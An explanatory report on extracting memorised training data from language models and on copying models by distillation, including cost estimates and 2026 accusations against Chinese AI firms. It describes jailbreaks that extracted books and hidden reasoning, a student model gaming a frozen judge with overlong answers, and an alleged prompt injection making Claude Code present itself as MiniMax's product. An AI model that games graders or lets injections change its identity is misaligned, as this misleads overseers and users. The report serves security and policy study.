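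Researchers found that a certain repetitive task made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and produce text like a model without alignment. With $200 of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data, including personal contact details, code and paragraphs from novels. The longest was more than 4,000 characters and came from a website's terms of service. OpenAI later blocked the attack, which hardly worked on other models. A test on Gemini 1.5 Pro recovered passages from only 23 documents.

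The researchers checked whether a passage came from the training data by searching for it in nine terabytes of public web text, so they could confirm only passages that were already public. The experiment shows that alignment had hidden memorised text without removing it, but it can't show how much confidential text a model would reveal.

### Fine-tuning and the recall of books

Several developers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, without giving them the weights. Fine-tuning can undo the training that stops a model from repeating memorised text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) spent $3 fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 1,000 documents so that it would continue any text it received. The share of its answers containing memorised text rose from 0.3% to 10%, or to 24%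 when the examples were passages the researchers had already extracted from ChatGPT.

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, recovered much longer texts by fine-tuning models on a task that the developer of a writing assistant might plausibly use. They divided books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained models to expand the summaries back into the original text. They used the commercial fine-tuning services for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a rented training service for the open model DeepSeek-V3.1. Then they gave the models summaries of other books and generated 100 answers for each summary. The test covered 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors.

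The main measure was the share of a book's words that fell within a matching run of at least five words in any of the answers, excluding phrases already in the summaries. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged about 7%, and its longest match was 26 words. After fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone, the models averaged 49% on books by other authors. The longest matches exceeded 460 words.

Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well, but fine-tuning on machine-written stories recovered very little text. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on real books reactivates text the model memorised in its original training. A test on Llama-3.1-405B, an open model, supports this. The version without alignment reproduced up to 92% of a book by their measure. Alignment reduced recall to 10–25%, and fine-tuning raised it again to 50–80%.

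These percentages are easy to misread because most of the matching words were in runs of five to nine words. Runs of more than 50 words covered only about 3% of a book on average, though they reached 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* for GPT-4o. The totals also combine 100 answers to each summary, so no single answer contained close to half a book. Liu and colleagues made the summaries from the books, so a rival without the text would need another source for such detailed descriptions.

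Some models reproduced most of a book without any fine-tuning. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 77% of the first Harry Potter novel and Grok 3 reproduced 70%, counting only long, nearly exact passages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers used a jailbreak that sends many randomly altered versions of a request. Claude then reproduced 96% of the novel, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, at 4%. Most of the attempts recovered 10% of the book or less, even though the researchers had mostly chosen books that an open model was known to have memorised. The four commercial models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

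### Measuring the risk

A company can't rule out leaks by trying a few attacks, since a rival may try better ones. Some developers instead rely on indirect measures such as differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that the finished model would be almost the same with or without any one record. Another is membership inference, which tests whether an outsider can tell that a record was in the training data.

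Liu, Evans and Xiong prove that good results on these measures don't guarantee protection from extraction. Both measures concern how much a record changes the model, whereas extraction depends on how likely the model is to produce the text. Suppose training on a passage raises its probability from one in a trillion to one in a billion. The thousandfold increase may reveal that the passage was in the training data, but nobody is likely to extract it. Conversely, a model might produce a famous passage half the time even if one copy were removed from its training data. Differential privacy limits the effect of that copy, but the passage remains easy to extract.

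They propose a direct measure called $(l, b)$-inextractability. A model meets it if a rival needs at least $2^b$ queries on average to obtain any protected passage of $l$ tokens. If $p_z$ is the rival's best chance of obtaining passage $z$ in one query, then

$$b = -\log_2 \left( \max_z p_z \right).$$

$b$ is 10 if the easiest passage has a one in 1,024 chance of appearing, and 0 if the model is certain to produce it.

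To estimate $p_z$, the company gives its model the text before each token and notes where the correct next token ranks among the model's candidates. A rival who controls the sampling settings can limit the choice to the top $r$ candidates and make them almost equally likely. The token ranked $r$ then has a chance of at most $1/r$. If the three tokens of a passage rank first, second and fourth, the chance of obtaining the passage is at most

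$$1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{8},$$

so $b$ is 3. This is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that the rival knows the text already and can choose the best settings for every token, which no real attacker could do.

A score that looks safe for one passage may not be safe for a large collection. If a rival would accept any of $M$ protected passages, $b$ can fall by as much as $\log_2 M$. With about a million passages and a $b$ of 30 for each, the chance that a query returns one of them could be as high as one in 1,000.

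The measure also lets a company compare defences. In tests on passages from books, training Llama-3.1-8B further, both to follow instructions and to avoid verbatim copying, reduced the share of text that was extractable at $b = 32$ from 20% to 0.4%. Such a gain may not survive fine-tuning by a customer, given what Liu and colleagues found with the larger Llama model.

### What this means for confidential or licensed data

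The recall found in books may not extend to confidential business information, although the law firm Beck Reed Riden, in *Verbatim Recall in LLMs*, sees "no reason to believe" it wouldn't. In Liu and colleagues' study, models tended to recall more of the books that had more ratings on the website Goodreads (a correlation of 0.70). Popular books and quotations from them appear in many places online, while a confidential memo may appear in the training data only once.

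The risk is probably higher when a company trains repeatedly on a small collection of its own documents. In experiments with a small model fine-tuned on emails from the energy company Enron, Liu, Evans and Xiong found that the texts easiest to extract were either repetitive, such as form emails, or unusually distinctive. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) describes attacks that target fine-tuning data. A rival could train its own model on the recovered data and might reproduce some of the original's abilities.

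A rival looking for confidential text also has to recognise it without a public copy to compare it with. Nasr and colleagues tested a partial solution in 2023, comparing how predictable each passage was to the model with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it. More than 30% of the passages this test rated most likely to be memorised turned up in a web search. A rival could therefore narrow down the candidates, but would still have trouble telling a real customer record from an invented one.

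Licensed text carries a different risk, because the licensor has the original and can run the test itself. A licence to train on a work doesn't necessarily allow the model to reproduce it. Two American courts ruled in 2025 that Anthropic's and Meta's training on books could be fair use, but the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the models reproduced their books at length. Liu and colleagues argue that evidence of recall could weaken the fair use defence in later cases. A German court ruled against OpenAI, finding that both the reproduced text and the memorised copy inside the model can infringe copyright. That ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues described it in January 2026.

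Beck Reed Riden also warns that a company claiming to have protected a trade secret shouldn't rely on a supplier's assurance that models don't store data. A company that trains its own model should test it for memorised training data before release, and again after fine-tuning if customers can fine-tune it. The company has more control over documents in a retrieval store, where it can restrict access to a file or delete it. Once a model has memorised a document, deleting the original file doesn't remove the text from the weights.

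## How is a model copied by training on its answers?

A rival that copies a model by distillation normally starts from an existing language model, often one whose developer has published the weights. This student model can already produce fluent text and has a good deal of knowledge before any training on the teacher's answers.

Developers train language models in two phases. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. In post-training, it first learns to imitate good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. It then usually undergoes reinforcement learning, where it attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. CNAS describes four uses for a teacher model: writing new training data, supplying reasoning traces, cleaning data from other sources, and grading the student model's attempts.

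### Choosing the questions and filtering the answers

A student improves mainly at what the questions cover, so a rival has to decide what it wants to copy. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried to copy both a single skill of ChatGPT's, answering short factual questions, and its general behaviour. For the single skill, they took ten examples from an existing test and had ChatGPT write about 6,000 more. For general behaviour, they didn't need to query ChatGPT, because its users had already posted many conversations online. One website alone supplied about 50,000 conversations after the researchers removed duplicates and non-English ones.

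More recent experiments usually take their questions from public collections. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), Chi, Wu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat answer 200,000 prompts from a public set of chatbot conversations.

The rival then discards duplicates and wrong answers. Wrong answers are easiest to find in mathematics and programming, where software can check a result or run the code. In other fields, the rival may have to use a strong model to choose which answers to keep. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI writes that most distillation is this sort of processing, which uses many tokens to produce a few good ones. Lambert adds that researchers have seen many cases in which a teacher's answers unexpectedly made the student worse.

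### Training with logits and with text alone

A company that distils its own model has the teacher's logits, and therefore the probability of every possible next token. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, train their students on a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - \alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}$$

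The first part, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$, is high when the student gives a low probability to the reference answers in the dataset. The second, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}$, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Budathoki and colleagues give them equal weight by setting $\alpha$ to 0.5. At each position in the text, the second part comes to

$$\sum_{v} p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

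where $p(v)$ is the teacher's probability for token $v$ and $q(v)$ is the student's. The sum is zero only if the two models agree on every token in the vocabulary.

A commercial API usually returns only text, so a rival can't calculate this sum. The standard substitute, according to *SODA* (2026), is supervised fine-tuning on the text the teacher wrote:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t} \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

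Here $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ in the teacher's answer, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. The loss is low when the student assigns a high probability to each token in the teacher's answer.

The difference is in how much the student learns from each position. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With logits, the student gets all three numbers at once. With text, it sees one token, perhaps the first, and the loss for that example is lowest if the student becomes certain of a choice the teacher was unsure about. If the rival could sample the same position many times, the average would lead the student to the right probabilities. But it would take about 100 samples to estimate the 60% to within roughly five percentage points, since

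$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 0.05.$$

An answer of 2,000 tokens has 2,000 such positions, and most of them never occur again in exactly the same context.

A rival without logits also can't have the teacher score the student's own writing token by token. Chi and colleagues explain that this matters because a student trained only on the teacher's text never practises continuing from its own text, including its own mistakes. It has to do this when it works alone.

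### Using the teacher as a grader

The teacher can still help by judging each of the student's own answers as a whole. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the general procedure, in which the student writes several answers to a question and learns from feedback derived from the teacher's text. This is most useful for tasks that a simple program can't mark. CNAS gives the example of converting a large codebase into another programming language, where only a capable model can tell whether everything still works.

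The student's answers change as it learns, so this kind of grading has to continue throughout training. Lambert thinks it very unlikely that a rival could run live reinforcement learning through access spread over many accounts. It's easier to collect the teacher's answers once and train a separate judge on them, as Chi and colleagues did. Their judge gives each answer a score $D$ and learns to tell the teacher's answer $y_T$ from the student's answer $y_S$ by reducing

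$$-\log \sigma\big(D(y_T) - D(y_S)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The loss is about 0.13 if the judge scores the teacher's answer two points higher than the student's, and about 2.13 if it scores the student's two points higher. The student trains to raise its own score, and the judge keeps training so that it can still tell the two apart. In a test where the judge was no longer updated, the student learned to exploit it within about 300 training steps and began writing extremely long answers.

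### Why reasoning traces are valuable

In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) measured how much a student gains from reasoning traces, using DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that lets users read its reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, on 10,000 questions with different amounts of R1's output. They tested it on competition mathematics (MATH500), physics, chemistry and mathematics problems (JEEBench), and programming (LiveCodeBench).

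| What the student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% | 28.9% |
| R1's answers | 61.0% | 21.6% | 25.4% |
| Answers and short summaries of the reasoning | 63.0% | 24.0% | 25.6% |
| Answers and R1's full reasoning | 72.2% | 43.7% | 33.2% |
| *R1 itself* | 91.6% | 87.1% | 74.9% |

Training on answers alone made the student worse on all three tests. Training on full reasoning raised its JEEBench score by 15 points, to half of R1's. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, a student completed 41.5% of tasks after training on the teacher's steps with reasoning and 33.6% after training on the steps alone. When each piece of reasoning was cut off at 500 characters, the student completed only 31.0%, perhaps because it learned to stop reasoning partway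 through.

A copier would use a jailbreak mainly to get reasoning that an API is meant to withhold. Lambert's later *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* argues that copied data matters most when a student model first learns to reason, and that rivals get this data by making an API return its hidden reasoning. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) recovered what appeared to be hidden reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but the attacks stopped working after the researchers reported them.

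Hiding the reasoning may not be enough to prevent copying. Zhang and colleagues trained a second model to write plausible reasoning for a given answer, then used it on answers and summaries from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which hides its reasoning. The same Qwen student scored 43.7% on JEEBench after training on this reconstructed reasoning, compared with 27.6% after training on the answers alone. But the second model had learned from R1's reasoning, and training the student directly on R1's reasoning also produced 43.7%. In that experiment, a rival could have got the same JEEBench score from an open model alone. When the second model learned from a much weaker source, the student scored 31.6% after training on the reconstructed reasoning, compared with 19.7% after training on the source's own. Reconstruction is therefore most useful to a rival when the model that hides its reasoning is much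 better than any model whose reasoning the rival can read.

A student trained on refusals learns to refuse, so a rival that wants an ability the teacher withholds has to jailbreak the teacher or find examples elsewhere. The training experiments described here didn't need to do either, because they all used questions the teacher would normally answer.

### What copying costs

Suppose a rival wants a million answers of 2,000 tokens each from a model that charges $15 per million tokens of output. The bill is

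$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \times \frac{15}{1{,}000{,}000} = 30{,}000 \text{ dollars}.$$

If the teacher's training run cost $300 million, within the range CNAS gives for frontier models, the answers cost one ten-thousandth as much.

The $30,000 excludes the cost of the questions and of hidden reasoning, which the customer pays for but cannot read. Zhang and colleagues paid $173.28 for 10,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini, enough to buy about 3,850 tokens per query at $4.50 per million output tokens. Work by agents produces still longer records. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, so a million exchanges would cost $150,000 to $375,000 at the price in the example. Even $375,000 is a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

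A more serious problem is that the comparison counts only the cost of the answers, which are one part of what the student needs. Someone had to pay for the student's pre-training, even if the rival got the weights free. The rival also needs staff, computers and many trial runs. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. The price of the teacher's training run also leaves out its developer's failed experiments, so both costs in the comparison are too low.

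Reinforcement learning is probably the largest omission. Most of its computation goes into generating the student's own attempts, and Lambert points out that another model can't supply these. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that copied data mostly gives a student a quick start, after which the large gains come from its own reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 without any examples of reasoning, which showed that the quick start is optional, though training was less efficient without it. CNAS considers the start more important, because a student that begins with better examples can solve harder problems during reinforcement learning and so learns more from it.

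These views are compatible if copying saves time and computing power without replacing the rest of the work. Epoch AI roughly estimates that copying can reduce the computing power a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold, and describes the evidence as patchy.

### How well copies imitate style

In 2023 several teams announced cheap copies of ChatGPT that seemed nearly as good as the original. Gudibande and colleagues tested this by training open models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's conversations. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, paid reviewers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

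The copy had mostly learned to sound like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model did the same 13% of the time before training on ChatGPT's answers and 81% of the time afterwards, about as often as ChatGPT itself when asked again. But on standard tests of knowledge, programming and problem solving, the copies did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes worse. The reviewers had often missed mistakes that the copies stated confidently. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a rival would gain more from a better starting model than from more of ChatGPT's answers.

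They also noted that they had used only simple methods, and students have improved greatly since then. Chi and colleagues' best student, Qwen2.5-14B, scored 52.1 for its chat answers, while its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7. However, the student had already scored 50.0 before training on the teacher's answers. Another model, GPT-4o, awarded the scores by comparing each answer with one of its own. Because this test put an open model of that size within two points of GPT-5-Chat before any copying, it can't show how much of the teacher's ability the student acquired.

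### How well copies learn a narrow skill

Copying a single skill already worked in 2023. In a study by Gudibande and colleagues, a model with 13 billion weights correctly answered 20% of a set of factual questions before training, compared with 31% for ChatGPT. Training the model on 6,000 examples aimed at such questions raised its score to 27%, while training it on general conversations instead lowered the score to 15%.

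Reasoning skill transfers well from one model to another. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's output, and Epoch AI compares their scores on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and a test of graduate-level science (GPQA). R1 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token.

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
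| Student with 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smaller students lost little on MATH but much more on the harder tests. A developer made these authorised copies with full access to its own model's reasoning, so a rival working through an API might do worse.

The amount of data seems to matter a lot. DeepSeek's student with 7 billion weights scored 92.8% on MATH, while Zhang and colleagues' student of the same size and family reached only 72.2% on a subset of the same test, even when trained on R1's real reasoning. That reasoning averaged about 6,100 tokens per question, so Zhang and colleagues' 10,000 questions supplied roughly 61 million tokens. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion, some 65 times as many. The two teams tested their models differently and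 may not have started from the same version of Qwen, so the difference in data probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Students can also learn practical work from a teacher. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) describes training agents on more than 200,000 records of open models working through programming tasks. The agents fixed 61.7% of the software problems in a widely used test, SWE-bench Verified, and 36.8% in a harder one, SWE-bench Pro. The teachers' weights were public, so this wasn't an unauthorised copy, but a rival could collect the same kind of records from a closed model if the rival could see the model's reasoning.

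### How well copies acquire general ability

It's much harder to tell whether a student has acquired a teacher's general ability. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do well on the tests their developers had in mind and worse on everything else. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled from larger ones, come close to the originals on many tests but often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. In direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, which means many users wouldn't notice the difference.

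Measuring the effect of copying on a leading model would require training it twice, with and without the copied data. CNAS notes that nobody outside the companies has the data to do this, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores alone can't isolate the effect. Chinese models are closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles, but this could equally be because their developers copied the skills that are easiest to copy or because they concentrated on those that are easiest to sell.

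A copy may match or outperform its teacher at some tasks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, argues that the White House memorandum's view of copies as less capable than the originals is no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. Much of any advantage over the teacher probably comes from the copy's own training.

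### What happens to the teacher's safety behaviour

A rival that copies a model's useful answers may end up with a less safe model. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) sent 48,000 questions from public medical datasets to Meditron-7B, a medical language model. They then trained Llama 3 8B, a general open model, on 25,000 of the question-and-answer pairs. These pairs were all harmless, so they included no examples of Meditron refusing a dangerous request. The training took 16 hours on one processor, and they estimate that the copy cost about $12.

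They then tested the models on 50 handwritten requests for dangerous or unethical medical help, and on 5,000 more that another model generated. They used an automated classifier to label the responses as safe or unsafe.

| Model | Answered instead of refusing (50 prompts) | Unsafe responses (50 prompts) | Unsafe responses (5,000 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B (teacher) | 14% | 66% | 48.9% |
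| Llama 3 8B before training | 78% | 46% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3 8B after training | 94% | 86% | 65.3% |

The classifier rated the student's and the teacher's responses differently on ten of the 50 prompts, and each time it rated the student's as the unsafe one. Even a student trained on only 1,000 of Meditron's answers gave unsafe responses to 68% of the prompts.

The increase is large, but the study is weaker evidence about copying than its title suggests. By the researchers' count, Meditron refused 86% of the handwritten prompts, yet the classifier marked 66% of its responses as unsafe. At least half of its responses must have counted as both refusals and unsafe, so one of the two measures is unreliable. The student was also a poor copy. Its answers to ordinary medical questions were less similar to Meditron's after training than before, scoring 0.42 rather than 0.50 on a common measure of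 similarity in meaning. Jahan and Sun acknowledge that their handwritten prompts don't cover longer conversations, and that other training methods might give different results.

They also didn't train a student on harmless medical text from another source, which would have shown whether the teacher contributed to the change. Budathoki and colleagues made a similar comparison with students from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families that already refused most harmful requests. They trained each student on about 15,000 harmless instructions, with and without a teacher. On one test, Gemma's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 16% to 51% with a teacher and to 53% without one. On another, Qwen's rose from 18% to 31% with a teacher and to 32% without one. Only Llama's rose much more with a teacher, from 12% to 40% on that second test, compared with 23% without one.

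In most of these cases, further training weakened the refusals with or without a teacher. Access to logits doesn't prevent the problem, since these students learned from the teacher's full probabilities. The format of the training text mattered more. Gemma's rate rose only to 19% when the researchers left out the markers that normally separate the user's words from the model's.

Safety behaviour can transfer if the training data contains it. Gudibande and colleagues' copies became less likely to produce toxic text as they were trained on more of ChatGPT's conversations, because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT does. The starting models also had little safety behaviour to lose. A rival that removes refusals from its data as useless examples would have to do its own safety training.

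Distillation can also make a model less safe in some ways and safer in others. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary chat models. The distilled models produced stereotyped content more often on harmless prompts (10.5% compared with 4.9%), but they were better at protecting private information. In one test designed to make the models disclose it, the distilled models did so 50% of the time, compared with 97% for the ordinary models.

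## Who has been accused of copying rivals' models, and how strong is the evidence?

American AI companies and government agencies have accused eight Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. Most of the evidence against them comes from query logs that outsiders can't read. Elon Musk has testified that his company, xAI, "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

### OpenAI's case against DeepSeek

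DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It seemed to reason about as well as OpenAI's o1, at a reported training cost of roughly $6 million, and critics soon suspected that DeepSeek had trained it on OpenAI's answers. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, Microsoft's security researchers had seen people allegedly connected with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. OpenAI began complaining publicly about such copying in early 2025. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

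OpenAI gave more detail in February 2026, when it told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from American models automatically, and had got around OpenAI's restrictions by sending requests through third parties that hid where they came from. The passages that Just Security quotes don't give the number of answers collected or describe what DeepSeek did with them.

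Google also reported in 2026 that attempts to distil its models had increased over the previous year. The campaign against Gemini's reasoning traces used more than 100,000 prompts and was smaller than any of the three that Anthropic described in February.

### Anthropic's account of February 2026

The 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026 belonged to three campaigns of very different sizes:

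| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | What linked the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

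DeepSeek is the best known of the three, but it accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges, compared with nearly 80% for MiniMax. DeepSeek may still have gained a lot from them. Some of its requests had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning. Others asked for acceptable replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these replies to train its own models to avoid censored topics.

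Anthropic discovered the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of that model's launch.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from proxy services that resell it. One of these services ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Because accounts in the same network may serve different buyers, attribution is harder and the number of accounts is a poor guide to what any one company did. Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in its attributions, which it bases on internet addresses, metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases on reports from other companies that saw the same actors on their own services.

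### The larger campaigns of summer 2026

Anthropic next accused Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. In a letter to American senators, Anthropic described 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). Lawfare gives the dates as 22 April to 5 June.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them:

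| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Rough daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot are calculated as if both companies were active throughout the three months. Alibaba's total partly overlaps the figure in the June letter, so the two shouldn't be added together.

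Alibaba's software added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before its answer. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to train three generations of Qwen. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. It says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days, and that both companies also collected Claude's reasoning for training. Anthropic's API hides the raw reasoning and returns a coded reference to it, but the companies allegedly found a way to make Claude turn the reference back into text in a new conversation.

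The relayed requests contained confidential material from customers who didn't know Anthropic would receive it. Anthropic mentions surveillance footage uploaded by someone it believes was connected with the Chinese military, and live credentials for a Russian government database. It could describe these cases only because it had access to what the requests contained, so its attributions don't depend on account details alone.

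The exchange counts measure unauthorised use, only part of which was distillation in the strict sense of generating examples to train a student model. Zhipu used most of its roughly three million exchanges over one ten-day period to have Claude clean up text it had already collected. Some of Moonshot's and DeepSeek's exchanges served paying customers.

The other two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax, are accused of getting transcripts indirectly. SenseTime allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently so it could keep its customers' exchanges.

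Jailbreaks had a clear role in some of these campaigns. One company, which Anthropic doesn't name, sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

### The American government's advisory

The most detailed official accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory that the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published on 8 September 2026. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.AI and StepFun. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development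 work.

Some of the advisory's dates can't be right. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 (August), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the end of September). DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Even Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model on the list, came out a month after R1.

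The most likely explanation is that the agencies combined several versions of DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, and later American models could have contributed to the updates. The agencies would still have the wrong end date. The error matters most for the original R1, whose success started the argument, because most of the listed models didn't exist when DeepSeek trained it.

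The entries for other companies have similar problems. MiniMax allegedly used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November, so the data could only have gone into a later version. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes for anyone to use. It also includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and "Nano Banana", which are the same model. The lists look as if someone copied model names from records without checking which models were used to train which.

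The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, an accusation that Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology adviser, had already made in July. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, a date inferred from Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), so Moonshot had at most 37 days to use Fable's answers. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Quartz (2026), and pre-training a model that large takes long enough that Fable's answers could probably have contributed only to the final stages. Anthropic's September report doesn't clearly support the accusation. In its account of Moonshot, Anthropic says that the vast majority of the relayed requests went to Opus, an older and less capable line of models, and doesn't mention Fable.

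It is hard to tell how much the advisory adds to what the companies had already published. SecureWorld's summary includes MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours and DeepSeek's requests for step-by-step reasoning, both of which Anthropic reported in February. If the agencies took these details from Anthropic, the advisory doesn't independently confirm them. The agencies do add accusations against StepFun, which allegedly spread its requests over pools of employees' accounts. SecureWorld notes that the agencies give no direct evidence that the Chinese state directed any of this.

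### MiniMax and Claude Code

Of the accusations in these cases, only the one in the advisory expressly mentions prompt injection. NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax used Claude Code for its own programming work and tried to convince the agent, through prompt injection, that it was MiniMax's own product. The agencies don't include the text of the injections or say whether they worked.

They also don't explain what MiniMax wanted. A model trained on Claude's conversations may learn to call itself Claude, so MiniMax may have wanted transcripts in which Claude already used the new model's name. It may also have wanted to show Claude Code to its own staff or customers under another name. In either case, the injection would have changed how Claude described itself, but MiniMax could have collected Claude's programming work without it.

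### What outsiders can check

To prove distillation, an accuser has to show that a company sent the queries and then trained a model on the answers. Logs can be strong evidence of the querying, especially when they lead to named researchers. Proof of the training is normally on the rival's own computers, but in some cases Anthropic seems to have seen what was happening on them, because the companies used Claude for the work itself. SenseTime, for example, had Claude write its distillation software and then launch and monitor the training runs.

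Anthropic hasn't released the logs, so outsiders have to trust its reading of them. It also competes with the companies it accuses, and in its February post it used the findings to argue for export controls, a policy it already supported. These interests are a reason to want someone else to examine the evidence, though they don't imply that Anthropic made the numbers up.

Musk's testimony doesn't depend on anyone's logs, and a company head has little reason to invent an admission that his company distilled a competitor's models. He said only "partly", so it's unclear how much xAI took, but his admission shows that companies outside China do this too. DeepSeek allegedly distilled Grok 4 as well, so some of what it got from xAI may have originally come from OpenAI.

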